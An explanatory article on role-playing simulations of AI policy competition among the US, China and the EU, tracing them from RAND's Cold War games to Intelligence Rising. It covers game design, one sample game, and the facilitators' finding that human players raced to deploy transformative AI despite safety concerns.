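# Role-playing simulations of AI policy negotiations among the United States, China and the European Union

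## What are these simulations, and why use them to study AI policy?

In role-playing simulations of AI policy, people act as governments and AI companies and play out several years of AI competition, or one AI crisis, in a few hours. Researchers use them to explore how the United States, China and the European Union might compete or bargain over AI. Teachers use them to let students and officials try out decisions that nobody has yet had to make. The method descends from political games that American strategists developed in the 1950s to think about the Cold War.

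In one game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU (which has no single president with comparable powers). A facilitator ran the game, described the world, and decided how fast AI advanced and what each president's actions achieved. When the game ended, in 2035, unemployment was 17.1 percent, but social services such as a universal basic income kept most people content. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars. Several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, and their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 percent. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes this outcome as typical of the early, loosely structured games. The outcome depended on both the players'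 choices and the facilitator's judgement, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

A role-playing simulation is an exercise in which people act as assigned decision-makers and respond to each other's choices. A wargame is a role-playing simulation of conflict or competition in which the players' decisions change what happens next. Some wargames are not military, such as those companies run about market share. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation that usually lasts two to five hours, and most AI policy games take this form. Full-scale wargames can run for more than a week and take a year to plan, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

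Written scenarios also describe possible futures, but their writers decide what every actor does. Forecasts are meant to state what will happen or how likely it is. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, holds that games do not predict the outcome of a crisis but can show how and why an outcome came about. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, however, treats the technique as a forecasting method: an administrator asks people to play the parties to a conflict and uses their decisions as the forecast. Armstrong reports that this was more accurate than unaided expert opinion, though for decisions in particular, well-described disputes. Forecasting from a game that covers ten years of unknown technology is much harder.

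Mathematical game theory, despite its name, is even less like a role-playing simulation. A game theorist specifies the players, their possible moves and the value to each player of every combination of moves, then works out what rational players would do. In a role-playing simulation, the moves and values can be left open, and the players' own decisions replace the calculation. The game designer Volko Ruhnke defends this substitution by arguing that humans tend to be good at simulating other humans.

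### From Cold War games to AI

The two approaches competed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (Emery, 2021) reconstructs the episode from RAND's archives. In the mid-1950s, RAND's mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" with fixed rules, hoping its results would predict the consequences of a given US strategy. The players jointly managed nineteen countries, each with an economy of five commodities. A table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb. In one type of attack, the target lost 50 percent of its capital and 30 percent of its population. In one play of the game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who ran an invented Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries.

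RAND's social scientists thought the design absurd and made a rival game under the same name. Specialists on each region played the governments of the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. They could make any move unless referees rejected it as implausible for that country. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The group played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. Thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, spent almost all their working time for a month on the last round.

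Nobody in the social scientists' game used a nuclear weapon. One participant, W. P. Davison, recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Emery thinks this happened because the game's realism made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the two games also differed in their players, their rules and how much each side could see of the other's position, so comparing them cannot show that realism was the cause. Still, two groups in one institute, gaming the same conflict in the same years, got opposite results from different designs.

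The social scientists' version was the one that spread. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, recommended it for education, testing strategies before they are used, and finding problems that need further research. The State Department looked into using it for training, and Davison took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). There the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield ran a three-day game in 1958 in which ten teams of senior scholars and officials handled a coup in Poland. Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, considered teaching the clearest success but called using games to predict the future "the ultimate temerity", partly because Americans, however dramatic their acting, might not react as people from very different cultures would.

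RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the Washington-Moscow hotline to a 1961 game. US government games on Vietnam, which began in 1962, pointed to a long war. The first produced the lesson that US troops, once sent in, "will be there for some time", according to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The United States sent troops anyway, so a game can produce a sound warning without changing policy. RAND researchers also studied the games themselves. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) used three experimental games to examine how a game's structure affects its players' decisions, and how escalation in games compares with escalation in real crises.

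Role-plays about AI came much later. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, tried a role-play about AI strategy. It had three players and, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". Avin and others developed the idea into Intelligence Rising, in which teams playing states and technology companies compete to build radically transformative AI, with effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Avin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that studies of AI futures had not used role-play before.

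### Does AI competition suit the method?

Role-play is slow and expensive, and for many questions a spreadsheet or a good essay is better. Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, wrote in 1996 that role-play should be kept for high-stakes problems that are too complex for standard methods of decision-making. For problems of this kind, Avin and colleagues take three further conditions from Parson and add two from Armstrong.

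Parson's first condition is that the key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several actors. Competition between the United States and China fits well, because how much either government spends on AI, or how far it restrains its companies, depends on what it thinks the other is doing. The EU fits less well, because it is unclear whether its decisions change what the other two do. The first structured game that Avin and colleagues designed had seats for the American and Chinese governments and for one company from each country, Alphabet and Tencent, but none for the EU. A game can leave open how much influence the EU has only if someone plays the EU and the rules let that player's choices affect the outcome.

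The second condition is that the available choices are ambiguous or poorly known. AI policy easily meets it. In the early games, players taxed technology companies or broke them up, poached researchers, bought firms for their secrets and interfered with rivals' hardware supplies. Even after the designers had built a formal system for AI research, some players bypassed it and founded new organisations. Because players have this freedom, the facilitator has to decide what happens when one of them does something no government has ever done.

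Parson also asks whether large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together. Any serious agreement on AI would require this, since it would involve ministries, armed forces, companies and, in the EU, 27 member states. Small games reproduce this badly, because one person playing "China" never has to persuade a reluctant ministry and one person playing "the EU" never has to find a majority. Bloomfield dealt with this by dividing the American team, with some players as civilian and military leaders and others as Congress. That takes more people and time than most tabletop exercises have.

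Armstrong adds the conditions that people expect large changes and that the decision-makers are in conflict. If only small changes are likely, forecasters can extrapolate from the past without a game. In 2020, people disagreed about whether AI met the first condition, and Avin and colleagues admitted that their game assumed fairly rapid progress, partly because it made for better drama. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had described feeling unprepared for the speed of real progress, even after years of simulating it. The assumption of rapid progress looks much safer now, although designers still choose the pace in each game.

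The United States and China are plainly in conflict. The United States and the European Union have conflicts too, but they are also allies, so a game about those two would have less of the friction that Avin and colleagues think produces inventive moves. When designers choose a topic because it is full of conflict and then give the players opposed goals, conflict is the expected result. Researchers can therefore learn little from the fact that it appears, and should look more at how the players handle it.

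### What a policy game can establish

Even if a topic passes all five tests, the game can still answer the wrong question. Elizabeth Bartels, a national security gaming researcher, distinguishes four kinds of game that can inform policy. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise them.

System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop. If specialists on China and on semiconductors play through an export ban together, the organisers learn what the specialists believe and where they disagree, but not who is right.

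In alternative conditions games, the organisers vary the setting and compare the decisions. They might run one crisis several times, half the time with a reliable way to check whether the other side is keeping an agreement and half without. This is the design that could show that a condition changes behaviour, but it is also the most demanding, because it needs many runs that are alike in everything else. According to *Parson* (2007), a blog summary of the 1996 chapter, Parson found free-form games unsuitable for most experiments because they are hard to repeat in a controlled way.

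Organisers use innovation games to look for options outside the status quo. One run can be enough, because an idea needs to turn up only once. The hotline is an example, if RAND's account is right. Organisers then need other methods to test whether the option would work. They use evaluation games to judge participants' actions against a standard of what they ought to do. For instance, they could compare a team's response to the theft of an AI model with the government's emergency plan, though the judgement would be unreliable if the plan were flawed.

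In all four, the organisers must collect data because they want to learn about the problem. A teaching game aims to change the players, so it can succeed even if nobody writes anything down. The teacher may also know the lesson beforehand and steer players towards it, which would spoil a piece of research. This matters for the evidence on AI because Intelligence Rising is primarily a teaching game. One of the aims CSER gives for it is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible to the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that it is still useful for exploring plausible futures, since players may attempt almost anything. That is a fair argument for using the game to generate possibilities and hypotheses, but it was not built to measure how often governments would race or cooperate.

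### The things that would never occur to you

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known argument for using simulations to find possibilities instead of relying on a clever analyst working alone. He was an economist and a pioneer of game theory, yet he defended free-form crisis games. *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007) describes his defense of them in an exchange of drafts inside RAND in 1964, and *Thomas Schelling* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, quotes at length from his 1987 essay on the subject.

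Schelling argues that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He calls this an impossibility theorem. An analyst who writes out China's options is limited to those the analyst can think of. In a game, someone else chooses China's move, and the analyst has to deal with it. A player who promises to pause AI development may discover in this way why the other side does not believe the promise. Schelling accepts that games also motivate people, help them memorise facts and let them try out policies they would not yet dare to propose, but these benefits do not show that ordinary analysis could not, in principle, reach the same results.

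Schelling's theorem is hard to dispute as a statement about one mind, but it does not show that only a game will help. A critical colleague can also supply ideas that the analyst lacked. A game adds a goal for that colleague to pursue and a situation that neither of them planned. The theorem also applies to the game's designer, who cannot include in a fixed menu moves that would never occur to them. So the more closely the rules restrict the players, the less chance there is of the surprises Schelling valued.

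A half-day crisis simulation at Georgia Tech produced an outcome that its director, Parv Mahajan, said he could not possibly have predicted. The university's AI Safety Initiative and its Model UN club invited faculty members to represent governments, companies and other organisations, including the AI developers OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave them invented press releases and intelligence reports. One of these invented documents, a preliminary report from the World Health Organization, said that pathogens created with the help of AI were spreading across Central Asia. The player representing China quickly closed the country's borders and brought back pandemic-era lockdowns, which caused confusion abroad and shook the world economy.

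This illustrates Schelling's point, because the move had not occurred to the person running the game. It might well have occurred to someone else, though, since China had closed its borders and locked down its cities only a few years earlier, during the Covid-19 pandemic. Mahajan also concluded more broadly that such an extreme response "tells us so much about how unprepared countries might react", but one move by one professor in an afternoon cannot support that. The move does give planners a good reason to ask how a sudden Chinese border closure would affect everyone else, and specialists on China would have to judge how likely it is.

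## How is an AI policy game built and run?

Before play begins, designers decide who takes part, what actions the rules allow, who determines the effects of those actions, how much time a turn covers and when the game ends. Each choice makes some kinds of behaviour easier to observe and others harder. For example, a border closure can surprise the organisers only if the rules allow it and someone then decides its effects.

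### Purpose, actors and roles

Designers first decide what the game is for, because that affects everything else. The designers of Intelligence Rising wanted players to take rapid AI progress seriously, so they made technology advance faster than their own median estimates, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain. This works for teaching, but the game can't be used to study how governments would behave if AI advanced slowly.

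A game's purpose also affects how much the facilitator intervenes. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers. When no team spent anything on safety research, the moderator told them that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, and that working together might still save them. Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the session, wanted players to feel "how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". The same warning would have undermined a study of whether officials notice the danger unprompted.

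A game can reveal only the decisions of the actors it includes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues defend their small cast of governments and large companies by arguing that very few actors hold most of the power over AI, so adding others might change little. Yet they concede that small start-ups, which appear in the game only as outside shocks, were leading the development of the most innovative AI. This weakens their argument considerably, because a game in which nobody plays a start-up cannot show how one overtakes the large companies.

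Other designers have added roles. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, made a game with five teams: the American and Chinese governments, a leading AI company, a rival company focused on safety, and a bloc of the European Commission, Britain's AI Safety Institute and allied countries. Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame* adapts an exercise by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and gives roles to meat producers, animal advocates and their funders. The organisers first ran the original exercise unchanged to learn how it worked. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* describes The Endgame, a live role-play in Berkeley with about 40 players. That many players can form factions and spread rumours, but no facilitator can follow every conversation.

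Intelligence Rising usually puts two or three players on each team. They have to argue before they act, so an observer can hear their reasons, whereas a lone player can decide without explaining anything. The first structured version gave each organisation two named roles, such as a president and a defence minister, or a chief executive and the head of the AI laboratory. Avin and colleagues saw alliances form between the heads of rival laboratories, which could not have happened if one person had spoken for each company.

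Each player then receives a role sheet describing what their actor wants and can do. In the home-made variant of Intelligence Rising described in *AGI development role playing game*, the organisers write goals, resources and weaknesses for every group and keep them secret from the other groups. Players often need this help. Avin and colleagues found that many had some idea of what an American president cares about but knew much less about what a technology executive does day to day.

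The more closely players must follow a brief, the less their play shows about their own judgement. Contrary Research tells its Chinese team to close the gap in computing power, so a Chinese team that races is partly following instructions. The organisers of one AI Futures Project exercise used the brief more experimentally, making China's leaders competent and opposed to both human extinction and American dominance of AI. Most other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to act. If organisers also run the same game with an ordinary Chinese brief, they can begin to see how the leaders' aims affect the outcome.

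### Time, secrecy and resources

Most AI policy games start in the present or a few years ahead. The early free-form games began anywhere between 2020 and 2028. A near date lets players use what they know about real leaders and treaties. With a later date, the facilitator has to invent the intervening years, and the players respond partly to those inventions. The drawback of a near date is that it soon passes, as the mid-2026 start of Contrary Research's game already has. The designers of Intelligence Rising chose a fast pace partly for teaching and partly for the practical reason that it brought very advanced AI into a political world that players would still recognise.

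The length of a turn varies much more. A turn covers three years in the home-made variant, two years in Intelligence Rising and six months in Contrary Research's version. Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an AI Futures Project exercise whose 30-minute rounds each covered a few months, with the pace of AI progress fixed in advance. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe a crisis exercise they ran at RAND, in which about one week passes between the two turns.

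Turns that cover a long period leave room for treaties, elections and new industries, but they give players less time for each decision. A round of Intelligence Rising also lasts about 30 minutes, so one minute of play represents roughly 24 days. If a round in Adler's exercise covered three months, a minute represented about three days. A player who takes two minutes to answer a threat lets about seven weeks pass in Intelligence Rising and less than one week in Adler's exercise. Organisers who want to study crisis decisions need shorter turns, which show little of the slow work of building institutions.

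Players take some actions in public and others in secret. Secret actions let a team cheat on an agreement without the others seeing it, and let an observer compare what the team promised with what it did. They also prevent rivals from responding, so too much secrecy makes it hard to study deterrence, which works only if the other side knows what it faces. In Contrary Research's game, all teams submit one to three secret actions each at the same time, after two minutes of open talks and two minutes of private ones. Intelligence Rising requires each team to take at least one of its two actions in public.

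Designers also have to decide whether to score each actor's power numerically, though a free-form game can do without this. Scores make concessions visible, since a team that gives up a point of cyber power has clearly lost something, and they give the facilitator a way to compare strong and weak actors. However, a single score can combine very different capabilities. A country with a large navy and one with a large nuclear arsenal could have the same score for military power, though they would have different options in a crisis over Taiwan.

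### Adjudication, ending and debrief

In the simplest exercises, nobody determines the results of the players' decisions. Players explain what they would do and the group discusses it, but their answers don't affect later events. Sometimes the organisers write the outcomes in advance. Every group then faces the same events, which makes groups easy to compare, but the organisers cannot observe how a decision would have changed what came next.

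If players' decisions have consequences, the facilitator can decide what they are. This works for any action, including one that nobody foresaw, but the outcome then depends on one person's view of the world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that even three facilitators who had designed Intelligence Rising together differed in how they handled the nationalisation of a company and determined the safety of an advanced AI system. Designers can instead appoint a "white cell", one or more people whose only job is to adjudicate. In a matrix game, adjudicators use a table to weigh an action by the resources that players hold or commit to it. Both methods make rulings look less arbitrary to the players, and a matrix also records why an action succeeded.

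Dice remove only part of the facilitator's discretion, because someone still has to decide when to roll and what counts as success. They teach players that a sensible plan can fail. They also make it harder to draw research conclusions from a single game, which shows only one of many possible outcomes, so a winning strategy may just have been lucky. Adler, who played the AI system, even rolled dice to determine his character's values.

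In Contrary Research's game, an AI system reads the five teams' actions together, narrates the results and updates four private scores for each team. Contrary Research has banned dice and promises "no luck", but this probably does not remove chance, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. Players also have no obvious way to inspect the assumptions behind a ruling.

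How a game ends affects how people play the earlier rounds. The home-made variant stops after its fifth round. Players who know which round is last can break an agreement in it without fear of retaliation, and an observer cannot tell whether the agreement would otherwise have lasted. The early free-form games usually continued until radically transformative AI appeared. This makes them useful for studying the decision to build or release such a system, but poorly suited to studying how people would live with it afterwards.

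A debrief follows play. In the early games, the facilitator revealed any hidden facts, and players judged how well their actors had met their goals. Players also named the developments that had surprised them and recorded disagreements with the facilitator's rulings, which gave the organisers some protection against their own blind spots. Contrary Research reveals each team's scores and secret objective at this stage, so a move that looked irrational may turn out to have served that objective. But players already know the outcome when they explain their decisions, and may give neater reasons than they had at the time. Notes taken during the game are a useful check on this.

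### From free play to the rules of Intelligence Rising

In the free-form version, players chose their roles, sometimes after a briefing of 15 to 30 minutes with the facilitator. A game had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. Players negotiated, submitted private actions and then announced public ones. The facilitator decided the results, occasionally with a random number generator, and gave individual teams any private information. The facilitator then opened the next turn with a "world update" for everyone.

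Avin and colleagues encouraged players to be a little adventurous. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought the real actor had only a 10 percent chance of doing. This is a sensible way to explore unlikely events, but players who apply it loosely will produce too many of them. The games touched on subjects from hardware supply chains to religion, but the designers struggled to identify patterns because the roles and scenarios kept changing.

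The first full set of rules was written at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 and revised twice in 2020, first after trial games and then for online play during the pandemic. According to CSER, fixed roles and rules made sessions more consistent and let people with less expertise play and facilitate. The online rules stayed largely the same from 2020 to 2024 and were used in the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed.

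*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, uses the same four teams as the first structured game: the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has four scores. It can spend hard power on military action, soft power on persuasion or legislation, cyber power on hacking or defence, and budget on strengthening the other three or hiring researchers.

In each two-year turn, a team takes two policy actions, which its players describe in their own words, and separately assigns all its AI researchers, or "talent", to projects. Teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together. The designers allowed only two policy actions per turn to make attention scarce. A government gets twelve over the game's six turns, or twelve years, so its choices show fairly clearly what its players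 consider most urgent. But real governments can do many things at once, and a team that never regulates AI may just have run out of actions.

Research follows a technology tree. The first version had so many branches that some players chose at random. The online version has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world and the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Early advances help players succeed later because they bring resources and open up products and capabilities. For example, a general language model gives its developer one more unit of talent. It also makes possible a text-completion product worth one point of budget and an automated propaganda capability worth one point of soft power.

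At the fourth and highest level, research can lead to two systems that count as radically transformative. One is AGI, which the designers define for this game as an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), in which many specialised systems together do the work that a single general agent might do.

The facilitator resolves actions with several six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success. In the first structured version, a team rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project. If one success is enough, the chance of success with *n* dice is 1 − (2/3)^*n*, or 33 percent with one die, 56 percent with two and 80 percent with four. Each added unit of talent therefore raises the chance by less than the one before.

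Several rules bring in pressures from outside AI research. Global stability starts at 7 on a ten-point scale, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and the United States holds an election every two turns. The facilitator also makes checks when a team secretly breaks an agreement or a government tries to nationalise a company. Players can use actions to reduce predefined "concerns", which represent the harms of AI applications. Gruetzemacher told Axios, in *Seeing the future of AI*, that race conditions in the game are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. This may also be true in the real world, but it may partly reflect the rules, which schedule such changes for the United States and not for the game's other government.

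A team wins if it leads every other team by three points in one of the four powers for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if a team develops either system without adequate safety measures. A separate roll decides whether the finished system is safe, so a team can carry out its whole plan and still make everyone lose. The rules don't allow all four teams to win together, though players may prefer a rival's victory to a collective loss.

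In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" based on research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this addition from their analysis, so the 43 games they studied cannot show whether the policy tree helps players govern AI better.

The range of games has kept growing. Besides the online and tabletop games, CSER lists an educational board game and free-form versions for large groups and for senior decision-makers. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that has run Intelligence Rising since 2022, also has a game on a narrower subject, Science 2030, which covers five years of AI in scientific research. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) announces it in a session with Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

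### One game from start to finish

One online game shows how the rules and the facilitator's rulings combine. Two people played the United States, and one each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. The facilitator and three of the players later wrote an account of the game.

China's player had played before and knew how secret moves worked. China began with five points of cyber power against America's four, and the player put large resources into secretly increasing that power. China had bad dice rolls in the first two turns, but the investments brought recurring benefits, and its lead still grew. In public, China offered to be a responsible power if the United States and Alphabet shared their AI methods.

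The American players wanted cooperation on safety. They began with a pledge to publish all safety research and, over six simulated years, progressed to the "Singapore Agreement", named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. Under the agreement, the United States would stop Alphabet from researching new AI capabilities, and China would stop Tencent. The American players expected this to freeze the race, but the facilitator pointed out that companies without players, such as OpenAI and Sony, would continue their research. Alphabet and Tencent spent soft power to persuade those companies to stop.

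After American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan in the game, the facilitator ruled out further AI talks for that turn, and China had to announce that it was backing down. Later, while copying a draft under time pressure, China's player left out a line that committed China to a no-hacking agreement and reduced its cyber power by one point. The Americans signed without noticing. The facilitator's summary does not mention the missing line, so someone who read only that summary would not know that China had avoided the concession.

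By then China was close to winning through its lead in cyber power. To prevent this, the American team agreed to let Alphabet work on cyber capabilities in breach of the agreement. Alphabet's player used the opportunity to also research human-level decision-making for AI agents, the last step before AGI. The player meant to do this in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, and assigned the researchers openly.

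The facilitator did not let Alphabet hide the research after it had committed to it. The move had surprised him. He later thought that Alphabet, whose cyber power exceeded America's, could plausibly have kept the work secret, and that he should have rolled dice to decide. He also thought the open violation was less realistic, because a company with this intention would have worked in secret from the start. The breach was exposed because of a quick ruling and a misunderstanding of the rules, and everything that followed depended on that exposure.

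The American team had already used both its actions for the turn. One of its players spent about two minutes in dismay and only later thought of shouting that the United States was sending troops into Alphabet. China acted at once. Its player had considered anonymous cyberattacks, but the facilitator said in a private call that the world would condone military force. China spent three points of hard power on attacking Alphabet's headquarters and seven points of cyber power on damaging its servers and blocking an American response.

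The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent and therefore one die to roll for AGI, and the roll failed. The United States, under a newly elected populist president, tried to join a Chinese-led coalition. The facilitator gave this a very low chance of success, and that roll failed too. The United States then attacked China with nuclear weapons but could not remove its advantage. China spent years checking the safety of CAIS before deploying it, and a roll of a ten-sided die determined that it was safe. China's player used it to establish communist rule over the world.

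The game is better evidence about the agreement's weak points than about China's behavior. The agreement left out other companies, had no arbiter, and could be broken by a company with one signatory's quiet permission. Those weaknesses do not depend on the dice rolls, and a real negotiator could check a draft treaty for them. The attack should not be taken as evidence that China would attack an American company over AGI, because the player had not planned it and chose it after the facilitator's advice.

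The American player who regretted looking away also reported switching roles unintentionally, sometimes imitating a real administration and sometimes acting as "an altruist who infiltrated the government". The recorded moves would not have revealed these switches. The player had preferred cooperation to an American victory early on, but noted that this was a personal preference that nothing in the game rewarded, and wished for a version in which everyone could win together.

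### What different formats cost

Simpler exercises take much less effort to organise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe decision games, in which participants answer questions about a prompt and explain their reasoning. They say these games take one to two hours and little preparation. In RAND's two-hour exercises, 10 to 16 people discuss a prepared crisis over two turns, without having to prepare beforehand. Smith and colleagues kept the format simple so that they could repeat a scenario with different groups, and had notetakers record each discussion. Four runs with 16 players each take 128 hours of participants' time. Organisers get a range of opinions about one crisis, but they cannot watch an agreement form over a decade and then fail, as one did in the game above.

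A full game takes at least half a day. The 43 Intelligence Rising games took almost 200 hours in total, or a little over four and a half hours each. At that length, a twelve-player session uses about 55 hours of participants' time, more than a RAND run, and follows only one path through one possible decade. There is a three-hour version, but Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten the game do not work. Players need time to learn the rules and negotiate, and if time runs out, they miss the later turns, where the most advanced AI appears.

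Full-scale wargames can represent ministries, companies and allied governments separately instead of having two or three people play each country, but they need large teams of adjudicators and notetakers. *Utopia or Oblivion?*, by Gartenstein-Ross and Urban, describes a wargame outside AI policy that ran from 25 March to 10 April 2021. Long preparation is a particular drawback for AI, since the technology may change during a year of planning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest using quick decision games to develop narrower tabletop exercises on specific risks, which seems the better use of a small budget.

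Playing online saves travel and makes it easier to assemble people from different countries. Decision games lose little by moving online, but longer games lose more. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that people in the same room paid closer attention and came up with more creative actions. They also found it harder to follow events online, where players exchanged private messages and talked in several video calls at once. They did not think these differences changed the stories that emerged, but this was not tested in a controlled comparison. Online play also leaves a written record that is useful for research. Alphabet's player, writing a few days after the game, could check the chat history to see what China had announced.

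## Why do players race even when they think it dangerous?

Most people who played Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024 already knew something about AI and its effects, and many worked in the field or were training to join it, but they still raced. In the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, no team that had radically transformative AI ready to deploy held it back over safety concerns. The facilitators attributed this to competition, which gives every powerful actor an incentive to treat AI as a race and neglect dangers that threaten them all.

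### How the facilitators reached their findings

The evidence comes from the three people who ran the games. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together. The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024. Of these, 27 came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so their players had not seen the commercial rivalry that followed.

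The paper's full list contains 43 games. Five, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups arranged the other 38, which usually had 8 to 12 players. These included seven for university courses, seven for think tanks and other non-profit organisations, four for AI companies and two for insurers. The paper divides the 38 into 22 paid and 17 unpaid games, which add up to 39 because one of the paid games was at a conference.

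After a game, facilitators could fill in a form, listing the main events of each stage and ranking eleven themes, such as military threats and competition for researchers. They did this for only 17 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client. Otherwise they relied on memory, sometimes of games played almost four years earlier.

Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, gave each of the three facilitators the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how running the games had changed their own views. They put their answers on a shared online board and sorted the recurring behaviours into twelve groups. Writing the lists separately somewhat reduced the risk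 that one person's memory would dominate, but the facilitators had been exchanging lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

The authors mostly describe how often something happened in words, without giving a count.

| How often, according to the facilitators | What happened |
|---|---|
| Almost always | Companies raced when all research was public; at least one team championed AI safety |
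| Most games | Governments backed companies in a race; players deceived others through secret actions; someone stole AI models or research secrets; companies moved faster than government policy; computing power became a source of conflict |
| A "large minority" | Governments raced each other directly |
| "Quite a few" games | The side that was behind attacked the leader; American companies agreed to build autonomous weapons |
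| About a third of the most recent games | Competition over computing power led China to invade Taiwan |
| A few games | Someone used nuclear weapons; the powers agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly; AI was the deciding issue in a US presidential election |
| No games | A team delayed the final deployment because of safety concerns |

These phrases are too vague to convert into percentages. "Quite a few" might mean eight games or twenty, and 26 of the games have no form to check it against.

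### How a race starts

When all research is public, the technology companies almost always race each other. A company that publishes a breakthrough lets its rivals start from the same point on the technology tree, so it stays ahead only if it takes the next step sooner. That is easier with more researchers, so companies use their scarce policy actions to hire them, including from competitors, and favour projects that will attract more. For example, Alphabet might open research centres in Europe and Africa, while Tencent pays for university scholarships and recruits through its popular video games.

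A company that switches from open to secret research faces a different kind of competition, because its rivals then have a reason to steal its work. The facilitators found that the success of a team working in secret often depended on how well it could hack others or defend itself.

In most games, governments back their companies with funding, contracts or partnerships rather than restraining them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this comes naturally to the United States because its government is preoccupied with China and, like its companies, wants to develop AI quickly. In a large minority of games, the governments race each other directly. To do so, they often have to nationalise or partner with companies, which are better at AI research. When neither government intervenes much, American companies tend to get ahead of Chinese ones and often neglect safety, and China sometimes responds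 with force.

### Why safety work waits

The companies spend much of the negotiating time persuading both governments, including the rival one, that safety is important. But those aiming for radically transformative AI put most of their researchers on making AI more capable. They wait until they are close to the final technology, then hurriedly assign people to the missing safety research and urge everyone else to do the same.

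Gruetzemacher and colleagues fairly call this hypocritical, but the companies' motive is understandable. A researcher who spends a turn on safety does not advance the company in the race, and the safety roll comes only at the end. The company alone gives up that progress, and does so immediately, while everyone benefits if its system turns out to be safe. So companies try to get governments to pay for the work, or at least to make their rivals share the cost.

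Sharing safety research would reduce its total cost, but the facilitators point out that a team may keep its results private because publishing them could reveal how to make AI more capable. A rival may also lack the time or skill to adapt methods designed for a different system. One team can therefore reach the end of the game without safety work that another team finished years earlier. Running the games persuaded the facilitators that countries and companies would probably never contribute equally, and that some would have to pay for safety research even if others took advantage of them.

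### When several teams finish together

More than one team often completes radically transformative AI on the final turn, although players tend to imagine that the race will have one winner. This happens, for instance, when someone has published the last breakthrough or the facilitator has introduced it as an independent discovery. Each of these teams then makes its own safety roll, and a single failure ends the story badly for everyone.

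This makes a close race much more dangerous than a one-sided one. Suppose each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, independently of the others. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 80 percent with one system, 64 percent with two, and 51 percent with three.

A team can understand the danger perfectly and still deploy. Suppose it is sure that its rival will deploy whatever happens. Let *p* be the chance that each system is safe. The team values catastrophe at 0, its own success at 1 (even if shared) and success by its rival alone at *v*. Its expected value is *p* × *v* if it holds back and *p* × *p* if it also deploys, so deploying is better whenever *v* is less than *p*. At 80 percent safety, the team should hold back only if its rival's victory would be at least 80 percent as good as its own success.

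Real decisions are far messier, but the calculation shows that players can race without being ignorant or reckless. If a team thinks that losing to its rival would be almost as bad as extinction, *v* is close to zero, and it will deploy even a system that it considers very dangerous. The calculation also suggests that a team would be more willing to wait if it believed its rival would wait too, or if defeat were less frightening. The second point may explain why the facilitators came to think that agreements guaranteeing each side's autonomy were often necessary for a good outcome.

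### Nobody chose to wait

The study's most striking finding is that no team delayed deployment. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy the option to delay. By then, the players had usually heard hours of argument about safety, and some had made those arguments themselves as heads of AI companies. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation, and one might have expected such people to be more cautious than average.

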